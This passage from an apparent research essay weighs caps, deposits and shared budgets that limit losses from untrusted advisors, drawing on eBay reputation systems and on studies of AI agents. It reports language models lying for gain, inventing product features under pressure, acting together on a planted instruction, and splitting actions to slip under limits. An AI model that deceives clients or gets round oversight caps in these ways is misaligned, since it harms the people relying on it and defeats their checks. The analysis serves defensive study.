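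### Whether larger stakes make language models lie more

Some other experiments vary what a model gains by lying. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) tested language models in short games where one player sends a message about its own move before the other player chooses. It varied the payoffs so that a false message was worth more or less to the model. The models generally lied more when they gained more by it. Each game was a single encounter, so the model had no track record to protect or exploit.

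*DecepEval* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. In tasks where the models used tools, eight of nine deceived more often when offered an incentive than under any other condition, such as pressure. This supports the assumption that gain matters to them, but the test compares different kinds of motive rather than small and large prizes. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) varies how far the advisor's preferences differ from the client's, again in a single meeting.

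Results are mixed on whether higher stakes go with more deception. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared the stakes of each prompt with how deceptively Llama 3.3 70B answered it. In two sets of prompts, higher stakes went with more deception. In a third, the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, and it was more likely to report serious violations than minor ones. The researchers consider the relation still very unclear.

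One possible explanation is that a high stake can mean either a large gain for the liar or a large harm to someone else. In the models of advice these go together, since a peak decision is large for both parties. A language model trained to avoid harm may become more honest as the possible harm grows, even if it would lie for a gain. A cap would then restrict its advice on the decisions where it is most reliable. It isn't safe to assume this without testing the particular model, because results from the first two sets of prompts suggested the opposite.

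In the ten-round games that Shi and colleagues ran, language models often began by lying and became more honest. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In a game about contributing to a common fund, it and GPT-5.2 started by breaking nearly all their announcements and ended by keeping most of them. This is the reverse of building trust in order to betray it, but every round carried the same payoffs, so the models had no large decision to wait for.

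GPT-5.2 became less honest over time in only one game, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and over a third by the fifth. These breaks seem mostly unplanned, although the pattern looks like early trust followed by exploitation. GPT-5.2 had anticipated the break in its private plan for the round in only 4.5% of cases. The figure was above 90% in the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke the most announcements.

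A cap that relies on deterrence also requires the advisor to connect its lies with the income it loses. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using language models that wrote product listings. Even when instructed to be honest, models under competitive pressure invented product features in 63% to 80% of their listings. They invented far fewer when complaints lowered their ratings and cost them sales, but only if the researchers added a note after each fall in rating asking the model to reconsider what it had been doing. Stating the rating rule in the prompt did not lead the models to reason about their own conduct in the same way. An advisor like this may keep lying under a cap that makes honesty more profitable, because it hasn't worked out why its income is falling.

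## What such limits cost in online marketplaces

Online marketplaces face the same problem with sellers that a client faces with an advisor of unknown motives. A seller can collect good ratings on cheap goods, then take payment for expensive ones and vanish. Researchers have proposed various kinds of caps as remedies, and a test of one on real sales shows roughly how much a cap burdens honest people.

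Kerr (2007), in *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces*, gives the example of an eBay seller who completes five honest $1 sales, then takes $1,000 for an item she never sends. eBay weighted all ratings equally, so after the buyer complains, she still has a score of 4 and 83% positive ratings. Post, Shah and Mislove (2011), in *Bazaar*, found a real eBay seller who made more from two fraudulent sales than from hundreds of honest ones.

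Kerr puts the usual time between payment and rating on eBay at one to three weeks, so a seller can cheat many other buyers before the first complaint appears. An escrow service could hold the money until the goods arrive, but Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) report that buyers rarely used one.

### How Bazaar sets its ceiling

Bazaar caps each sale according to the past trade that connects the buyer and the seller. When a buyer reports being satisfied, the marketplace records a link between the two, with a weight equal to the price. Later sales between them add to that weight. Before any new sale, the marketplace calculates the maximum flow between buyer and seller, which is the most that could run from one to the other by all routes together if the links were pipes and the weights their capacities. If the price exceeds this flow, the marketplace flags the sale as possibly fraudulent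 and can then block it or require escrow.

Suppose Ann has sold Ben goods worth $5, and Ben and Carl have traded goods worth $100. Carl has never dealt with Ann. Every route between them runs through the $5 link, so he can buy from her for at most $5. If he buys something for $4, the marketplace sets aside $4 on both links until he reports back, leaving $1 and $96. Ann can't use the same $4 to support another sale in the meantime. What happens next depends on his report:

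| Carl's report | Ann–Ben link | Ben–Carl link | Ann–Carl link | Ceiling on Carl's next purchase from Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | $5 | $100 | $4 | $9 |
| Neutral, or no report | $5 | $100 | none | $5 |
| Cheated | $1 | $96 | none | $1 |

Ann can never steal more than the value of her honest sales, because each fraud uses up links that only honest sales create. Fake sales between her own accounts don't help her, since they add nothing to the flow between her and anyone else.

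Some of the penalty falls on people who did nothing wrong. When Carl complains about the fraud, the value of his link with Ben drops from $100 to $96, which gives him a slight reason to stay silent.

Bazaar limits the damage from fraud but doesn't necessarily deter it. Ann keeps her profit on $5 of honest sales and can then steal $5. If she always sells to Carl at the ceiling, the ceiling doubles each time and reaches $160 after five honest sales. A swindler would wait until then to steal unless she were very impatient. The stake-weighted account described earlier is stricter because it raises the largest permitted stake by only a third after each success.

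### The test on eBay sales

Post and colleagues collected 90 days of ratings from eBay's British site, covering 8.9 million purchases by 3.2 million users in five popular categories. They built the network of links from a random 80% of the ratings and ran Bazaar on the rest, to see how often it would flag a sale that had satisfied the buyer.

The estimate of how much fraud Bazaar would have caught comes from comparing the value of each seller's well-rated and badly rated sales. Where the badly rated sales were worth more, the excess counts as sales that Bazaar would have flagged.

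| Category | Average price | Honest sales wrongly flagged | Share of badly rated sales caught, by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectibles | £8.90 | 1.1% | 38% |
| Clothes | £9.73 | 1.1% | 30% |
| Home and garden | £16.57 | 2.4% | 32% |
| Electronics | £20.67 | 4.7% | 43% |
| Computing | £21.31 | 3.2% | 40% |

Across all five categories, Bazaar would have caught badly rated sales worth about £165,000, or 36% of the total. Not all of these were frauds, since some buyers complain about honest sellers.

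Honest sales vastly outnumber bad ones, so even error rates that look low can flag many honest sales. The purchases in the data were worth about £125 million. If the error rates applied to all of them, and the flagged sales had average prices, Bazaar would have flagged about £3.1 million of honest trade, or £19 for every £1 of badly rated sales.

When an honest sale is blocked, the buyer and seller lose only what they would have gained from it, while a cheated buyer may lose the whole price. But with 19 honest sales flagged for every fraudulent one, blocking all flagged sales is worthwhile only if the honest buyer and seller together lose less than about 5% of the price per blocked sale.

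This estimate could be too high or too low. Expensive sales are more likely to exceed a ceiling, so the honest sales that Bazaar flagged probably cost more than average. But 90 days is a short time to build up links, and a marketplace with years of records would make fewer mistakes. The estimate also leaves out any fraud that Bazaar would have deterred.

Requiring escrow for flagged sales would often be cheaper than blocking them. Post and colleagues say that the escrow service eBay recommended had a minimum fee of $22 and charged at most 3% of the price for larger sums. The average item in their data cost about as much as the minimum fee, so escrow made no sense for most sales. On a $1,000 item, however, it would cost around $30, which honest traders could usually afford.

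### What the error rates leave out

The test leaves out the users Bazaar would hinder most. Many users in the data made only one trade. They had no other links, so Bazaar would have flagged anything they tried to buy or sell. Post and colleagues therefore simulated only users with at least five trades. They state in their slides that the error rate of under 5% assumes new users have some way to get started.

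A newcomer could get links in two ways. Friends could vouch for her by creating links to her, which would put their own links at risk if she cheats. Or she could deposit money with the marketplace, which would then give her links of the same total value to random users. She would lose the deposit if she cheats.

The rule also restricts the buyers it is meant to protect, because the flow between two people can't exceed the total weight of either one's links. A buyer whose past trades come to £200 can't buy a £500 laptop from anyone without triggering a flag, however good the seller's record.

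New sellers are at a disadvantage even without a cap. The University of Michigan's *Reputation valuable for eBay sellers* describes a field experiment in which an established seller earned 7.6% more than newcomers. But a strict cap prevents sales that newcomers could otherwise make by accepting a lower price.

### Reputation as a sum of money

Another way to set the limit is by how much a seller could steal without making a profit. *Relating Reputation and Money in On-line Markets*, a Microsoft Research report by Swaminathan, Cattelan and colleagues (2008), defines a seller's reputation as this amount. The total price of everything she has on sale at one time cannot exceed it. If she takes payment for all her goods and delivers nothing, she steals no more than she has already spent in the marketplace.

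A seller's limit equals the fees she has paid, plus other costs the marketplace can verify, such as insurance and shipping, plus any deposit. The prices of the goods she has sold don't count, because she could fake sales to friends. Faking fees is harder, since she has to pay them. Each fraud reduces her limit by the price of the item.

Swaminathan and colleagues put eBay's fees at about a twentieth of the price. If only fees count toward her limit, a seller needs $20,000 of honest sales before she can offer a $1,000 item. With a $1,000 deposit, she could offer it on her first day, and the marketplace could use the deposit to reimburse a cheated buyer. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up $1,000 for three weeks costs a newcomer with savings about $3, but the limit is almost prohibitive for a newcomer without savings.

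A limit based on past fees works best against someone who joins the marketplace to cheat, because she has to pay as much in fees as she will steal. It is weaker against a once-honest seller who decides to leave. She can't recover her fees whether or not she steals, so anything she steals is a gain. A deposit deters her too, because she would lose it by stealing.

Swaminathan and colleagues also collected about 10 million sales, worth over $270 million, and compared each seller's goods on offer with her limit, counting only marketplace fees. Complaints rose steeply once the goods exceeded the limit by more than $1,000. They were over ten times as common at an excess of about $30,000 as at less than $1,000.

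This suggests that the limit identifies risky sales, although sellers who far exceed it may also differ from others in other ways. The report doesn't estimate how many honest sales a strict limit would block. Instead of a strict limit, it suggests that the marketplace show buyers how the risk rises with the price and let them decide whether to go above the limit.

### Trust as a balance

Kerr proposes limiting a seller's pending sales according to how many units of trust, or "trunits", the seller has earned. In Kerr's example, each trunit supports $5 of sales, so a seller with 20 trunits can have up to $100 of sales that buyers have not yet judged. To make a $50 sale, the seller sets aside 10 trunits. If the buyer is satisfied, the seller gets back 12 and can now support $110 of sales. If not, the seller loses the 10 and can support only $50.

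The reward gives the seller a reason to put off cheating. Suppose an item sells for $100 and costs her $60. If she takes the money and sends nothing, she gains $100 and loses her trunits. If she sends the item, she makes $40 and can cheat the next buyer out of $120. Waiting is better for her if her discount factor is above one half, and the same reasoning applies before every later sale.

Kerr and Cohen (2007), in *Towards Provably Secure Trust and Reputation Systems in E-Marketplaces*, prove that honesty always pays under this rule, given seven assumptions, including that buyers report honestly and that the seller can go on making honest sales forever. A seller who is about to leave can spend her whole balance on fraud, and Kerr acknowledges that this may be worse than under eBay's system, where a string of complaints warns buyers off. A swindler also has an incentive to wait while her balance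 grows.

Kerr's remedy is to let sellers buy and sell trunits, so that a seller who leaves can cash in her balance. A trunit that supports $5 of sales must then cost more than $5, or people would buy trunits just to cheat with them. A newcomer who wants to sell a $1,000 item would therefore have to spend over $1,000 on trunits first. She could resell them afterwards, so the purchase works much like a deposit.

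### Who pays

The rules differ greatly in how much honest trade they require before a large sale. The table applies them to Kerr's seller with five honest $1 sales, assuming that she has made no deposit and bought no trunits:

| Rule | Largest sale she can make next | Total honest sales needed before a $1,000 sale |
|---|---|---|
| eBay's ratings | no limit | none |
| Bazaar | at most $5 | at least $1,000 |
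| Limit based on fees | $0.25 | $20,000 |
| Trunits with a 20% reward | $6 | about $5,000 |

All three caps would have prevented the $1,000 fraud, but they are hardest on honest people who rarely sell but sell expensive things. A violin maker who sells two instruments a year at $10,000 each would pay $1,000 a year in fees, if she could sell them at all under the caps. Those fees alone would take ten years to add up to the price of one violin. With trunits, she would first have to sell many cheaper things.

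After a single honest sale, Bazaar would give a seller of expensive goods a $10,000 link, but only to that buyer. The link would help her sell to the next buyer only as far as past trade connects the two buyers. None of these limits would constrain a dealer in cheap goods for long.

Sellers also have to wait for their limits to rise. With a 20% reward, a seller who always sells as much as her balance allows needs 13 rounds to raise her limit from $100 to $1,000. If each buyer takes one to three weeks to report, this takes three to nine months.

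### From sales to advice

Like the Influence Limiter, these limits mainly burden people with short records. They also burden large transactions. Even over a narrow range of prices, eBay error rates rose from about 1% where the average price was under £10 to 3–5% where it was over £20. A low average rate of wrongly blocked sales is therefore a poor guide to the rate for the highest-stakes decisions.

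A marketplace can use price to measure what is at stake in a sale, but advice often has no price that reflects its importance. In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues compare Bazaar with Ostra, which limits unwanted messages, and SumUp, which limits bogus votes. Messages and votes have no prices, so both systems count each one as a single credit. If a client counted pieces of advice in the same way, an advisor could again build trust on trivial matters and then betray him on a decision that could ruin him. The client has to estimate the stakes himself rather than rely on the advisor, because an enemy would gain by making a high-stakes decision look ordinary.

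If a marketplace seller takes payment and sends nothing, the price is both the seller's gain and the buyer's loss. An advisor's gain can be much smaller than the client's loss. For example, she might earn a $500 commission by recommending a fund that loses her client $20,000. Forfeiting a $500 deposit would cancel her profit but cover only a fortieth of his loss.

All these rules depend on buyers finding out whether the seller cheated them. A buyer knows when a parcel never arrives, but a client may never learn that he received bad advice. Kerr's rule needs a verdict on every sale, and Kerr suggests the marketplace could treat a long silence as satisfaction. That would be dangerous for advice, because an advisor would build up her balance with every lie her client failed to notice.

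Blocking a transaction also affects buyers and advice clients differently. A buyer can often get the same laptop from another seller, whereas a client who goes without advice may have to guess. But the client can also follow advice in part, by moderating his answer or investing less, while a laptop is only useful whole. The eBay figures therefore don't show how much a client would lose under a cap.

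When a decision's stake exceeds his cap, a client can still pay for more protection, much as a marketplace requires escrow for a large sale. In the earlier example, a client who capped his reliance at 10 on a decision with a stake of 100 lost 22.5 by guessing on the rest. If a second advisor he had good reason to trust could settle the rest for less than that, he would do better to hire that advisor.

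## Can the client's total exposure be bounded?

Capping the stakes of each decision at 10 limits the client's total loss to 10 only if he catches a lie before the next decision and knows how much each decision matters and how it affects the others. Otherwise his exposure, the total he would lose before he reacts if the advisor began lying now, can be many times the cap. It can be larger still for a group of clients who share an advisor.

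### Lies that come to light late

If a client discovers a lie only after L decisions, an advisor can lie on all L of them. A client who follows her advice can then lose L times the cap, or 3,000 if the cap is 100 and the lag is 30 decisions.

A lag also makes an opportunist harder to deter. Once she has told one lie she will lose her position anyway, so she may as well keep lying until the client finds out. In the earlier example, where she works on commission and one decision in 100 has a stake of 100, the highest safe caps become:

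| Decisions before a lie comes to light | Discount factor 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 97 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 86 |
| 10 | none | none | 57 |
| 30 | none | none | 13 |

In this example, a cap can work only if she values a payoff L decisions away at two thirds or more of its full amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, no cap can work if L is above 40.

The calculation also assumes that the lag has a known maximum. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) describes a method by Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers that makes the same assumption. Players respond to each move only after the longest possible delay, when everyone has seen the evidence. For advice about a pension, the lag may have no known maximum.

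The client can limit his exposure by capping the total stake of all decisions whose results he doesn't yet know. Suppose he wants to keep that total to 100 and learns each result 30 decisions later. If he capped each decision separately, the cap would have to be 3.3, and he would lose about 24 on every peak by guessing on the rest of it. With a cap of 100 on the total, the 29 ordinary decisions before a peak use up 29, so he can follow her advice on 71 units of the peak and loses about 7. But if a second peak comes before he knows how the first turned out, he has to decide almost all of it unaided.

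The limit also becomes useless if the evidence never arrives. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, proposes withholding rewards for judging a paper until slow evidence such as citations arrives. In simulations, the system rarely settled whether a criticism was justified, because the evidence was seldom available. A client in that position would soon fill his limit with decisions he could never check.

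For a long project, the client can commit part of the money before a review and the rest after it. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (2026) analyzes this arrangement for an agent who always wants more resources, and finds that the prospect of a review can help get the agent to reveal what he knows at the start.

### One advisor with many clients

If 1,000 clients each have a cap of 100 and a lag of 30 decisions, one advisor could make them lose 3 million in total without exceeding anyone's cap. The loss could be that large only if every decision had a stake of 100. If one decision in 100 has a stake of 100, the others have a stake of 1, and clients face their large decisions at different times, about 60,000 depends on unverified advice at any moment.

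Having many clients can make an opportunist more honest, provided they tell one another about lies. If she lies to one, she loses the income from all 1,000, so if she lies at all, she does best to lie to all of them at once. But only about ten of them face a peak at any given time, so she can rarely gain much more than usual. If clients discover lies promptly, a discount factor of 0.8 is enough to keep her honest almost all the time without a cap, whereas with a single client it had to be above 0.9901. This protection disappears if all the peaks coincide, as they might in a financial crash.

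Many copies of one AI model pose a similar risk. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that when a vendor updates a model, every agent built on it may change its behaviour at once. It recommends a ceiling on the total value of recent actions across all such agents, as well as on each action.

Mohammadi (2026) simulated a shared limit of this kind in *The Irreversibility Budget*. Fifty software agents buy supplies for a company that lets each place orders of up to $50,000 but can tolerate a total exposure of only $250,000. A supplier's price then jumps, which makes buying look sensible to all of them at once. The company has the same problem as if they had all betrayed it together, even though none of them is lying.

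When only individual agents had limits, the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times what it could tolerate. Exposure was within the tolerated amount with ten agents but 48 times that amount with 1,000. Under a shared budget, the company subtracts each purchase's likely unrecoverable loss from the budget before approving it, and refuses any purchase whose loss would exceed what remains. This kept exposure at about half the tolerated amount, however many agents there were.

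The shared budget allowed all routine purchases before the price jump but only 14% of them during it. Afterwards, even routine purchases had to wait for a new budget period. The budget also failed to keep losses within the limit when the price jump made them harder to recover than the company had assumed. When the recoverable share of each purchase fell from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs.

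Stopping the agents once losses appeared worked less well. The company's exposure ended up 3% over its limit when it saw losses immediately, but reached 2.2 times the limit when it saw them after a delay as long as the buying spree.

Mohammadi also checked whether agents act together, using recorded test runs in which agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents took the same outside action, so an outsider may be able to turn many honest advisors against their clients at once.

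A shared limit of 100,000 for the 1,000 clients would cut the worst case from 3 million to 100,000. It would rarely restrict them as long as their peaks came at different times. If all the peaks came at once, each client could use the advice on only about 42 of the 100 units and would lose about 14 by guessing on the rest.

However, someone has to administer the limit. In the simulation, one company owns all the agents. Separate clients would have to report their decisions to a regulator, an insurer or the model's provider, and trust it to track their total exposure honestly.

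### One advisor with many names

A limit on each advisor also fails if she can use several identities. Prost notes that an attacker who can create identities for free gets a new budget with each one. The Influence Limiter avoids this by dividing one budget among all the identities it has to withstand.

An advisor can also abandon its name after a betrayal and start again under a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models AI agents that can do this. A better record brings an agent more business, which raises both its income from honest work and the amount it can steal.

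Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee on the business it handles, can steal all of that business, and has to spend 50 to re-establish itself afterwards. Even an agent that cares nothing about its future income would gain from stealing only if it handled more than about 53, so a cap below that would deter it. But if the 50 is an entry fee, every honest newcomer has to pay it too.

Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that grows with the amount of business, so that the penalty for betrayal rises with the gain from it. A growing deposit ties up more of an honest agent's money, which makes honest work less profitable and can change how much effort the agent puts in.

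### Christiano's protocol

Christiano proposed a protocol for large communities in 2014 and published it at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2016. In each round, two users have a chance to interact. If both agree, each gains or loses up to ρ and learns only their own result.

In Christiano's example, people can do one another favours. The giver loses 1 by doing a favour, and the recipient gains slightly more than that on average but sometimes gains nothing. When recipients gain nothing, they can't tell whether the other person did the favour at all.

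The protocol gives every pair of users a probability of interacting, which starts at 1. After each interaction, a learning algorithm uses the reported results to adjust these probabilities in small steps. The protocol separately tracks what users owe the community and gives less weight to the interests of those with large debts.

The protocol guarantees that honest users together do nearly as well as if they had known from the start who was honest and had dealt only with one another. The shortfall is within the bound given earlier, on the order of ρ × k^(2/3) per user. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100ρ per user over 1,000 interactions, or 0.1ρ per interaction, and it falls to 0.01ρ per interaction over a million. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, no matter how many dishonest users there are or how they coordinate.

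The bound is less helpful against one enemy with many clients, because each honest user raises it as much as a dishonest one does. With one enemy and 1,000 honest clients, the bound allows a loss of about 1,001 shares. Christiano leaves open whether a better bound could depend only on the number of dishonest users.

The protocol also assumes that the results of one interaction are available before the next begins. Late discovery is a problem here too, because the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of interactions that take place at once.

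Users also need verifiable identities, since the bounds are too loose to discourage an attacker from creating false ones. Christiano suggests that newcomers could pay a deposit of at least ρ before each interaction with an established user and get it back if the interaction goes well. Honest users must also report their results truthfully, although they would gain in the short run by understating them. Christiano calls the protocol far from practical and indicates that, with plausible numbers, its guarantee could require tens of thousands of interactions per user.

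### Small decisions that add up

An advisor can avoid a cap by splitting a large decision into small ones. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an AI purchasing agent that makes three purchases, each within the rules, which together exceed the company's daily limit. To detect this, the company must keep a running total and assign every purchase to the right account.

In another of Mohammadi's simulations, attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into parts small enough to pass every individual check. The whole sum went through without a shared budget, but only $459,000 did with one, however finely they divided it.

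A running total understates the client's exposure if several decisions together do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. Suppose a firm has five suppliers, and its advisor recommends replacing them one at a time with a company she secretly owns. Each of the first four replacements puts 1 at risk, because the firm can still turn to the suppliers it has kept. The fifth puts 100 at risk, because the new supplier can then charge what it likes. If the firm values each step at 1, its running total is only 5. It has to reassess the stake at every step given what it has already done, which takes much more work than adding up separate estimates.

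A client can sometimes use more advice by limiting decisions jointly instead of separately. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) studies a manager who knows more than the firm's owner but always wants to spend more than she does. If this bias is large enough and the owner sets a separate limit for each of two projects, the best she can do is fix both budgets herself. But she can still benefit from the manager's knowledge by fixing the total and letting him divide it.

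This works because the manager wants too much money for both projects, so his choice between them is still informative, whereas an enemy would put the money into the wrong project.

### Stakes that the client misjudges

If the client thinks the stake of a decision is 1 when it is 100, neither a cap of 10 nor a running total will protect him. An advisor who knows the true stake can wait for such a decision, or bring him one. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) notes that people who propose projects within firms may play down the risks, partly because larger investments build up their part of the business and can improve their pay and chances of promotion.

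In Mohammadi's design, trusted software sets the charge for each action based on the tool the agent is using, to avoid relying on the advisor's own estimate of the stake. It charges any action it can't identify at the highest rate that might apply. When the charges were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When they were four times too high, only 5% of the value of proposed purchases went through. Overestimating stakes is safer and easier to notice than underestimating them, but it can make the advisor nearly useless.

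A rough classification of stakes can still work better than a uniform cap. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) simulated an AI customer-service agent that handles refunds and account changes. A fixed cap left the agent about 75% of its authority but reduced the average loss only from $302 to $287. A budget that counted riskier kinds of action more heavily left the agent 77% of its authority and cut the loss to $147. Reducing the loss to $52 required cutting the agent's authority to 63%.

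The stakes of advice are harder to judge in ordinary conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compared separate language models that read the text with probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activity of the model giving the advice. With false alarms on 1% of low-stakes cases, the best language model caught 55% of high-stakes cases and the best probe caught 43%. The probe needed about a millionth of the computing power, but a client can use one only if he has access to the model's internals.

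Suppose one decision in 100 is a peak, and the client caps the stakes at 10 whenever the better detector raises an alarm. In 10,000 decisions, the detector would flag 55 of the 100 peaks, along with 99 of the 9,900 ordinary decisions. If an enemy can't see the alarms, her expected gain from lying at a peak of 100 falls to about 50. If she can see them, she waits for a peak the detector has missed and still takes 100. The detectors may also do worse in practice, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases from the test data.

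### A proposal for AI agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in February 2026, combines several of these safeguards. It proposes matching an agent's freedom to its reputation. An agent with a good reputation can have standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. For tasks that are important or hard to undo, it gets access only when needed and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. These rules could stop an agent that has built its reputation on trivial tasks from exploiting it on an important one, provided that someone recognizes that the task is important. The paper doesn't test this proposal experimentally.

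The proposal's main protection against errors discovered late is a deposit, which the agent can lose if the client challenges the work within a set period. If an error appears after that, the agent keeps the deposit and loses only reputation, which would not matter to an agent that had planned to leave. The proposal also includes circuit breakers that cancel an agent's permissions when its reputation suddenly drops. They can't act until someone notices the harm, so the client would still need a limit on decisions whose results he doesn't yet know.

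*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that many agents built on a few models could fail together. It suggests that organizations check the combined effect of the permissions they grant, but it doesn't propose a shared limit on losses across separate clients. A signed spending authorization can cap what one agent spends for one client, but a thousand such authorizations allow a thousand times that amount in total. The paper also suggests requiring a small deposit with every bid for work to discourage false identities. That deposit would be cheap for an attacker who stood to gain much more from a betrayal.

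It also acknowledges that an attacker can divide a harmful project into parts that look harmless, and that the harm may become visible only when someone combines the results. It advises clients to keep dividing a task until they can verify each part separately. This could make the problem worse, because a client who checks only the parts may miss what they do together.

The proposal relies on human approval when the stakes are high, and it warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without much thought. If the better detector above decided when to ask, nearly two thirds of the requests would concern ordinary decisions.
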